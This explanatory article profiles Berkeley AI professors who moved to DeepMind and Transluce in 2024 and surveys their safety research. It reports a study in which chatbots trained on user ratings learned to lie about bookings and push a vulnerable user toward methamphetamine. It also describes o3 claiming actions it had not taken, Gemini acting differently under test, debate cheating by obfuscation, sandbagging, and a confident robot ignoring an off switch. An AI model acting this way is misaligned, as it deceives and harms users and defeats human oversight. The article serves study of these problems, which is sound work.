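# Berkeley AI professors who moved to industry and new ventures in 2024

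## The Berkeley AI lab and its safety research before the moves

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, or BAIR, brings together the AI research groups of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2024 four of its professors took on large roles outside the university. Anca Dragan went to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, and Sergey Levine co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Pieter Abbeel joined Amazon when it hired the founders of his robotics company, Covariant.

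Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Dragan and Steinhardt worked on alignment or closely related problems at Berkeley. Levine and Abbeel mainly research robotics and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), so their moves are less directly relevant to AI safety. "Moved" is a loose description, because all four kept ties to Berkeley.

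### BAIR and CHAI

BAIR is a federation of research groups. Each is run by a professor, who leads doctoral students and postdocs, chooses the group's problems and raises most of its money through federal grants, gifts and company sponsorship. According to BAIR's description on Robohub's *BAIR Blog* page, it has over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students working on computer vision, machine learning, language, planning and robotics. Safety is a small part of this work. When BAIR (2026) congratulated that year's PhD graduates, it listed AI safety among their fields, which ranged from robotics to healthcare.

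The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, is the part of BAIR most devoted to safety. It opened in August 2016, and the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project that month. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that the centre was part of BAIR and was supported by gifts from independent donors. CHAI did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022.

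The centre was not large, but its student researchers published 32 papers in the twelve months to April 2023. Four students finished their doctorates in the same period. One went to DeepMind, one to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, one to the safety organisation FAR.ai and one to a postdoc at BAIR.

By the end of 2023 Dragan was known for her work in human-robot interaction, especially methods that let a machine infer what people want from their behaviour. She had begun to apply the idea beyond robots. In 2022 she, Russell and two colleagues published a way to estimate how far a recommender system shifts its users' preferences, and to penalise the system for doing so. Steinhardt worked on the reliability of machine learning. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. *Concrete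 Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote, turned a rather philosophical worry into a list of engineering problems. He later worked on interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a neural network produce its behaviour.

Levine was known for his work on robots that learn to turn camera images into movements, and on reinforcement learning from previously collected data. Abbeel won the ACM Prize in Computing for robot learning, as CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced. He had co-founded Covariant in 2017 and had worked at OpenAI before that. Both men occasionally published with CHAI researchers. Levine co-authored a 2023 paper that showed how to beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that, according to Russell, would not have fooled any human player. Abbeel's best-known contribution to safety is an earlier paper, which is a good example of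 what campus safety research could look like.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked when a machine would have an incentive to let a person turn it off. The worry is that a machine built to achieve almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

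The model has one robot, one person and one possible action. The action has a value U to the person. The person knows U. The robot does not, but its own aim is to get the person as much value as possible. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields E[U], the average of U over what the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, with the off switch working. The person lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)].

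Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm.

In general, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting never does worse on average than the other two options. It does strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one. This is the familiar theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, where the information is the person's choice about whether to switch the robot off. An earlier approach, by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

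The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If U is +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, acting at once yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9. The robot still waits, but gains only 0.2 by doing so.

The result depends on the assumption that the person judges correctly. If the person instead makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 14e, which beats switching off as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time. In the second example waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, and the robot does better to ignore anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would ignore a competent adult in the same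 way.

The paper analyzed human error under two convenient assumptions, that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever form the beliefs and errors take. CHAI (2022) counted the off-switch result among its extensions of the "assistance game", a model in which a machine works for a person whose goals it has to learn.

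All of this needed almost no computing power. The 2016 paper consists of a model, some proofs and a few plots that a laptop could draw. It assumes that the robot in its game has the same goal as the person from the outset, which leaves open the large question of how to train a neural network to have that goal, or how to find out whether a given network has it. That question was pressing by 2023, when Russell complained that a trained network does its task "according to unknown principles". Anyone who wants to discover those principles needs a network to examine. Students were able to get the Go result partly because KataGo, the program they attacked, is open source, whereas the leading language models were not.

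### What companies have and a campus lacks

Computing power is the most obvious difference. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips on which AI models train) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The computing power that goes into notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. A group at Berkeley is surely better off than the typical respondent, but not by enough to eliminate the difference.

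More hardware seems to increase research influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more total processing power tended to produce more highly cited work, while the number of GPUs mattered much less. Companies dominated the top of the range. This is a correlation, however, and strong groups also attract hardware.

Public money narrows the gap a little. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives academics computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Meanwhile, grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26%. The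 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that efforts to widen access were unlikely to do much about the divide in AI research as a whole.

Few notable models now come from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list compiled by hand by the research group Epoch AI, which includes 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87, academia produced one, and five were collaborations between the two. Berkeley had 20 notable models between 2014 and 2025, compared with 191 for Google.

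For safety research, the terms of access matter more than the number of models. Developers released 45 of the 95 models only through an API, which lets outsiders send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's parameters. That is enough to test how a model behaves but useless for most interpretability work. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, so outsiders could not rerun the training to see where a behaviour came from. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect, fill part of this gap, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. A campus group can examine the internals of these models, but it needs the developer's permission to do the same with a closed frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time.

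The pay gap between industry and academia has also grown for top AI researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2001, the top 1% earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021, they earned $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The data end before the chatbot boom, so the gap is probably wider now.

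The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Those who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and took out many more patents. These averages fit the Berkeley four imperfectly, since the rise in departures came mainly from young researchers who joined large, old firms, while Levine and Steinhardt were established professors who started small organizations.

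Stanford HAI found that 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, while the share who took academic jobs nearly doubled over the same two years to about 32%. It interprets this as a challenge to the "brain drain" story, but the figures don't cover professors. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said in the summer of 2026 that faculty departures had risen sharply that year, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Universities can hire more young researchers while losing more of the senior ones who supervise students.

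### Leave and outside work at the University of California

A professor at the University of California can work for a company without resigning. Section 025 of the university's Academic Personnel Manual (*APM*) sets the rules for every campus, and each campus sets its own procedures. The section sorts outside work into three categories by how likely it is to compete with the professor's duties. Category I, the most likely to compete, includes founding a company or taking an executive post in one, and it requires approval in advance. Faculty also report their outside activities every year.

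The other limit is on time. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows faculty on nine-month appointments 39 days a year for outside work in Categories I and II, roughly one day a week, and those on year-round appointments 48 days. Unused days do not carry over. Nine-month faculty have no limit in summer unless the university is paying them a summer salary, in which case they are again limited to one day a week.

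Running a company's safety department takes more than 39 days a year, so professors who take on a job of that size usually go on leave. They keep their university post while the university suspends some or all of their teaching and other duties. UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* lifts the 39-day limit during leave without pay but still requires approval for Category I work.

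OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established academics keep a university appointment at least part-time before ChatGPT was released. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who go to AI labs on leave to stay there, and said he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to poorly equipped students.

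### The four moves

| Public in 2024 | Professor | Organisation | Role | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind | Head of AI safety and alignment | AI laboratory of a large company |
| March | Sergey Levine | Physical Intelligence | Co-founder | Robotics startup |
| August | Pieter Abbeel | Amazon | Joined with Covariant's other founders | Large company, through a licence-and-hire deal |
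| October | Jacob Steinhardt | Transluce | Co-founder and chief executive | Nonprofit research laboratory |

In a licence-and-hire deal a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company.

Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. **What post did the professor keep at Berkeley?** Someone who consults one day a week still supervises students. Someone on full leave may not, though both keep the title.
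2. **What has the Berkeley group published since?** The average researcher who leaves for industry publishes far less, but a group that still has students and a co-supervisor can carry on for years.
3. **What access did the new post give that a campus lacks?** In safety research this means the inside of closed models, their training runs and the computing power to experiment on them. In robotics it means many robots and the data they collect.
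4. **Who controls publication?** A professor can generally publish a finding without asking anyone. An employee usually needs the company's consent, which matters most when the finding is that the company's own model is unsafe.

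## Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind

In February 2024 Google announced a new organisation for AI safety and alignment inside DeepMind, with Dragan at its head. The trade publication CXOToday described it as a division assembled from existing safety teams and some generative AI specialists, and complained that Google had not explained how it would work. The most ambitious part was a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. DeepMind had employed AGI safety researchers since 2016. Dragan's organisation put them under the same leadership as the people responsible for the safety of Google's current Gemini models.

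In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Dragan described her career as one long attempt to work out what a machine should optimise. She started with a robot arm, moved on to self-driving cars at Berkeley and Waymo, and now works on Gemini. The off-switch game came out of the same question.

Dragan has kept her position at Berkeley. Underline's *Anca Dragan*, a conference biography, describes her as an associate professor on leave to head the DeepMind organisation. In July 2026, FAR.ai's profile, *Anca Dragan*, listed both her Berkeley title and her DeepMind title, director of AI safety and alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* still lists her as running the InterACT Lab, her Berkeley group on human-robot interaction, though such pages often go years without an update. She has been at DeepMind for nearly three years.

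### Gemini safety and AGI safety

In 2024 the organisation had three parts. Gemini Safety trained the current models to behave safely. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team studied severe harms from more capable systems. The Voices of All in Alignment group worked on models that serve people with different values and viewpoints.

Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, leads the AGI team. The team had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted, after growing 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. Dragan's job was to run the whole organisation, and she was not personally responsible for each of its results. Shah and his colleague Seb Farquhar wrote the team's most recent account of its work without her.

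For years the AGI team avoided working on Gemini's day-to-day problems. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. But they now think that today's models probably resemble the systems that will greatly speed up AI research, so a method that aligns Gemini has a good chance of working on those systems too. If AI progress is very fast, a Gemini model released soon might be one of those systems.

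### From a finding to a released model

Most of this work reaches users through post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Post-training has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal favours the better of the model's own responses. Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for someone to design both kinds of training for Gemini Safety, in partnership with the AGI team. In outline, a finding has to pass through four steps:

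1. Researchers identify a bad behaviour and build a test that measures it.
2. They produce training examples of better behaviour, or a reward that favours it.
3. They train a version of the model with the change and compare it with the original. The AGI team has built AI agents that make this comparison quickly.
4. If the change helps and does not break anything important, the Gemini team adds it to the training of the next model.

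The first step can easily go wrong. In one case, the AGI team found that ambiguous instructions had made a model appear to be trying to preserve itself. Training the model to value its own survival less would have been the wrong remedy.

The last step is difficult because a released model has to satisfy so many requirements. Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there are probably a hundred of them, and that a change meant to improve one will affect others in ways nobody anticipated. The AGI team traced Gemini's safety properties largely to supervised fine-tuning, but Shah and Farquhar report that simple filters to delete examples of bad behaviour from the data fail. The team has also tried adding synthetic documents meant to instil good principles.

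Some protections, such as probes, don't rely on post-training. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of misuse as the model runs. DeepMind has put probes into production for Gemini, which required changes to many parts of Google's infrastructure. A university group could invent a better probe using an open-weight model but could not install it in Gemini.

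The move mainly gave Dragan more resources. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) lists access to frontier models, information about how Google produced them, and a great deal of computing power. In early 2025, Shah thought the team was far shorter of people than of computing power, roughly the opposite of the situation at a university.

### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the AGI team's overall strategy. Dragan is one of its many authors, as the bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* records. The paper divides the risks into four classes:

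- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something harmful that its developers did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one clearly at fault.

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It relies on finding dangerous capabilities early and keeping them away from people who would abuse them to prevent misuse. It has two lines of defence against misalignment.

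The first is to train a model that is actually aligned. This becomes hard when the model's work is too complicated for people to judge, because they may reward work that only looks good. The team's approach is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge. In a debate, for example, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right.

A dishonest debater can cheat by breaking an easy problem into so many hard pieces that the opponent cannot find the flawed one. The team devised a version of debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but cannot because of its own obfuscation.

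That is a theoretical result, and the early experiments were less encouraging. In tests the team had run by 2024, judges who saw a debate did significantly worse than judges who had all the information. Weak judges who had the same information as the debaters did no better with a debate than without one. The team suspected that the models were bad at judging and planned to train better judges. It has not yet published its more recent experiments.

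Another method, MONA, changes the reward instead of helping the judge. A model trained on the final outcome of a long task may learn to cheat through a series of steps, none of which looks suspicious on its own. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for setting up a trick that works later, even one the overseer would never have noticed. However, the model can only learn long-term plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

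The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed, and uses monitoring and access restrictions to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. Much of the monitoring depends on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model has to write down its reasoning to succeed at a hard task, so the relevant information should be there for a monitor to read. Many researchers thought this text was of little use because it often fails to reflect how the model reached its answer, but Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model does not need the text.

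*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made this argument. It was written by researchers from many organisations, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Dragan among them. The argument only works while models need to write in order to think. Farquhar and Shah now plan to work more on the case where models no longer need to.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without added protections could contribute to severe harm, for instance through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google tests its models against these levels. The protections can be security measures, which make the model harder to steal, or deployment measures, which make it harder to abuse.

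Google published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and the AGI team did much of the work. Version 2 explained more clearly which protections each level calls for. It also added a section on misalignment, the first in any company's framework, according to Shah and Farquhar. Version 3 added harmful manipulation as a risk. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

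Critics pointed out that the first version committed Google to nothing. The AGI team agreed, but said that the science was too young for commitments and that the important thing was to do the work. Google has since sounded firmer. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, then DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate protections, and that this level had not yet been reached. This is good to hear, but Google largely assesses its own work, and a company can abandon a promise made in an interview more easily than a written rule.

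### What the team publishes

Google decides what its researchers may publish, and it has let the AGI team release some unflattering results. The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool meant to split a network's activity into understandable parts, and then reported that they mostly did not help with practical tasks. It also reported that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised that it was being tested, apparently because it mistook the exercise for a test of strategic skill.

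Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on protections is unpublished. Some of the reasons are surely innocent, since adapting a known technique to a product rarely makes an interesting paper. But an outsider cannot tell whether Google held back a particular result because it was dull or because it was embarrassing. Members of the team have also advised outside researchers on more than 70 pieces of work in the last two years, and some of the team's ideas reach the public through that work.

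### The Berkeley group after the move

Dragan has continued to publish with researchers at Berkeley. In 2025 she co-authored a paper on letting people steer a recommender system by describing what they want, and another, with Levine, on training AI agents to empower the people they assist. Her output shows no sign yet of the drop that usually follows a move to industry, though some of this work may come from students who joined before 2024.

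The group's most important safety paper from this period is probably *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. Companies usually pay people to rate a chatbot's responses and train on those ratings, but ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, are cheaper and more plentiful. The paper examines what a model learns when it is trained directly on user ratings.

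Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users in four settings: emotional support, travel bookings, advice on whether to do something risky, and questions about US politics. The chatbots were small open-weight models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, the users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highly rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones. Some of the users were vulnerable, meaning they would give high ratings to responses that were bad for them.

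The chatbots reliably learned to exploit this. A booking assistant told users it had made a booking when it had not. A chatbot offering emotional support told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving well towards everyone else.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and that manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by g and lowers any other user's rating by l. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gains from manipulation only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so g has to be more than 49 times as large as l. A chatbot that can tell the users apart manipulates only the vulnerable ones, so it gains 0.02g on average and loses nothing. This also makes the problem hard to spot, since 98% of randomly sampled conversations will show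 good behaviour.

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round and having a second model remove harmful conversations before training. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem.

The study's obvious weakness is that it used simulated users. The researchers decided which users were vulnerable and what those users would reward, and the conversations contained enough clues for a chatbot to identify them. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but provides little evidence of how often real users would encourage it.

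Some evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Flattering everyone is less serious than singling out vulnerable users, but the incentive is the same one that Williams and colleagues had described.

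### The 2026 reorganisation

DeepMind changed a good deal around Dragan in 2026. In April Google agreed to let the US military use its technology, and several employees publicly resigned over it. On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, was stepping down as chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. 9to5Google (2026) quoted a memo that puts him in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

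Hassabis, like Kavukcuoglu, was responsible for Gemini, so safety already answered to someone who had to ship the product. Peers also argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some employees were more worried about DeepMind's standing within Google, since a senior vice president ranks below a chief executive.

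Commercial pressure may matter more than either. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff they had to speed up.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division in early September. That division handles lobbying and public policy. The responsibility team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

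Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that members of the team feared losing their independence. They also feared seeing less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and so not knowing which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

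This is hard to reconcile with what Google said two years earlier. In April 2024 it moved other responsibility teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. If closeness to the developers was valuable then, the staff had good reason to worry about losing it.

The reports concern the responsibility team, and Dragan's researchers appear to have stayed in DeepMind. They are probably still affected, because the AGI team works with partner teams on its risk assessments under the Frontier Safety Framework, and the weapons tests the responsibility team ran cover some of the same dangers.

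## Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce

Steinhardt launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is chief executive and she is chief scientist. According to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*, she studies representations in artificial neural networks and previously studied them in biological ones. Unlike Dragan, who had joined a company that builds frontier models, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wanted to examine such models from outside.

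Steinhardt has kept his post at Berkeley. *Jacob STEINHARDT*, a biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as an associate professor, and MATS lists him as a member of BAIR. Running a laboratory surely takes more than the roughly one day a week the university allows for outside work during term, so he is probably on leave at least part-time.

### The case for a nonprofit

The founders' main argument was that a company that wants to sell a model has a conflict of interest and should not be the main judge of whether the model is safe. In its launch letter, Transluce proposed to build open-source tools for examining AI systems and try them on open-weight models first, so that anyone could check the results. Once outsiders had vetted the tools, Transluce would take them to AI companies and governments, whose private assessments could then meet a public standard.

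Transluce's advantage over a campus group is mostly practical. The founders wanted AI agents to do most of the work of understanding other AI systems, which takes a lot of computing power and good engineers. Doctoral students can invent such tools, but they have little reason to spend years maintaining them for other people.

One reader of the letter objected that the public would "Goodhart" any metric it received, meaning that a measure stops measuring what it should once developers can optimise for it. An evaluator who keeps a test private can also count how often a company attempts it. This is a good argument against publishing a fixed list of test questions. It is weaker against a tool that generates new questions, although a company could train against that too.

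### Money and staff

Around the end of 2025, Transluce wrote an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, setting a fundraising target of $11 million for the year. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, including hiring engineers and increasing its computing budget tenfold. Another 15% would go to evaluating new models and urgent risks, and 10% to governance. Earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding at the time, and Transluce hoped to grow this into a sustainable business. It has worked as a contractor to the European Union's AI Office.

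Many of Transluce's donors work for the companies it studies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their own holdings. The companies themselves gave nothing. By November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them.

The technical staff include former startup founders and former Google DeepMind scientists. Conrad Stosz, who previously led the US government's centre for AI standards, joined in October 2025 to run governance work. Yoshua Bengio is an adviser, as is Percy Liang, who supervised Steinhardt's doctorate.

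### Describing and suppressing neurons

Transluce's first tools were for interpretability. A language model contains a huge number of neurons, small units that become more or less active as the model processes text. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has several hundred thousand, far too many for people to label by hand. Transluce automated the job roughly as follows:

1. The tool runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages in which a given neuron is most active.
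2. A language model reads these passages and proposes several descriptions of what the neuron responds to.
3. Another model sees only a description and predicts where the neuron will be active. The tool compares the predictions with the real activity and keeps the description that predicts best.

A second tool, Monitor, uses the descriptions. When a user asks Llama a question, Monitor shows which groups of neurons were unusually active. The user can suppress a group and see whether the answer changes.

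A reader of the launch letter used Monitor to examine Llama's answer that "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two r's.

This is a nice demonstration, but one corrected answer doesn't prove that the rupee neurons caused the mistake, because disturbing a model can change its answer for many reasons. A proper test would use many words and compare the results with those from suppressing other neurons at random. Short descriptions of neurons can also mislead, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

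Transluce has continued to defend the use of plain neurons. In November 2025 it argued that researchers need only a small number of them to trace how a model produces a given behaviour. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, praised this work in a comment on the Manifund appeal because it suggested that researchers could do without more elaborate tools.

### The propensity bound

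Some of the worst AI behaviours are rare. A model that encourages self-harm in one out of 100,000 conversations will probably pass a test with 1,000 prompts, but it will still encourage self-harm about ten times in every million conversations. In June 2025 Transluce introduced the propensity bound, or PRBO, to help find and measure such behaviour.

The user first describes the behaviour in ordinary language. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let s(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well y fits the description. The quantity of interest is the average score over the model's own responses, E_p[s(y)]. If the score is always 0 or 1, this average is how often the behaviour occurs.

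Sampling responses and counting is hopeless when nearly all of them score zero. The alternative is to use a second model, q, that deliberately produces responses showing the behaviour, and then to correct for how unlikely the original model was to give them. A standard inequality from statistics gives a lower bound of this kind:

log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

Suppose only two responses to a prompt show the behaviour, each with a score of 1. The model gives the first with probability 0.0008 and the second with probability 0.0002, so the true frequency is 0.001. If q produces each response half the time, the bound is 0.0008, or four fifths of the true frequency. If q produces the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, the bound is exact. Sampling directly from the model would take about 1,000 responses, on average, to show the behaviour once.

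The bound also helps an AI agent search for prompts. The agent writes realistic prompts and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the bound. If the reward depended only on seeing the behaviour, nearly all early attempts would score zero and the agent would have little to learn from. With the bound, it can tell when one prompt makes the behaviour slightly more likely than another does.

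Transluce tried the method on Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. The agents found that models would sometimes encourage self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The bound applies to the prompts the agent finds. It doesn't show how often real users write similar prompts, which would be needed to estimate the harm. It also depends on a fair score, and computing it requires the probability of each response, which is easy to get from an open-weight model but usually impossible from a closed one.

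### From interpretability to evaluation

Wired called Transluce a nonprofit interpretability startup, in an article that MIT News summarised. That description was reasonable at the launch, but Transluce's work now extends beyond interpretability. In April 2025 it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that the model's responses persistently described actions for the user that it had not taken. By November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed ten reports on evaluation, including one on mental health. Transluce also investigates incidents in which AI agents misbehave on the public internet.

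Transluce's most widely used tool is probably Docent, which analyses transcripts of AI agents' work. An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and a benchmark score doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is a good example of what the tool can do.

Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%. When Transluce ran the benchmark itself, the newer model trailed by 11.4 percentage points. It then used Docent to find out why:

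1. It took tasks that one model had failed and the other had solved, and paired a failed run with a successful one. A language model compared over 100 such pairs and wrote a short explanation of each failure.
2. Docent looked for patterns across the explanations. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long processes.
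3. Transluce checked this by counting. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer model led by 7 points.

The investigation took less than an hour. The Terminal-Bench instructions don't include the time limit, so the newer model had no indication that it should work quickly.

This makes a strong case that the time limit explains the lower score, but the 7-point lead is less informative than it looks because tasks where neither model timed out are probably quicker than the rest. The newer model might not lead on the slow ones even with unlimited time. Rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit would settle this.

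More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the evaluator METR, and it was part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. In *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), Transluce acknowledges a weakness of using AI to analyse AI: a coding agent can misread data or pick convenient examples and still produce a final report that looks fine. Docent now displays each step of an analysis so that a person can check it.

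### A foundation model for oversight

Transluce's most ambitious project is to train a model that specialises in interpreting other models. Transluce took an early step in December 2025 with "predictive concept decoders", which translate a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts and use the list to answer questions about what the model will do. The decoders could reveal things missing from the model's output, such as a hint it had used.

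Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, set out a much larger plan. He wants an assistant that can answer a question like "When does this model sandbag?", where sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The assistant would first turn the question into a short computer program. In Steinhardt's example, the program does the following:

- It generates 20 tasks of a given type, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
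- It gives the model each task twice, once with a label stating that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
- Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
- The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

Finding sandbagging then means finding types of task for which the program reports a gap. Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined question about a model can take this form. Other programs might retrain the model slightly or alter its internal activity and measure the effect.

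Running many such programs produces the training data. The oversight model sees some of a program's outputs and learns to predict the others, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Later it would practise on harder problems whose answers a computer can check, and finally learn to accept questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt says the training data can never be "wrong", because running the program always gives the true output.

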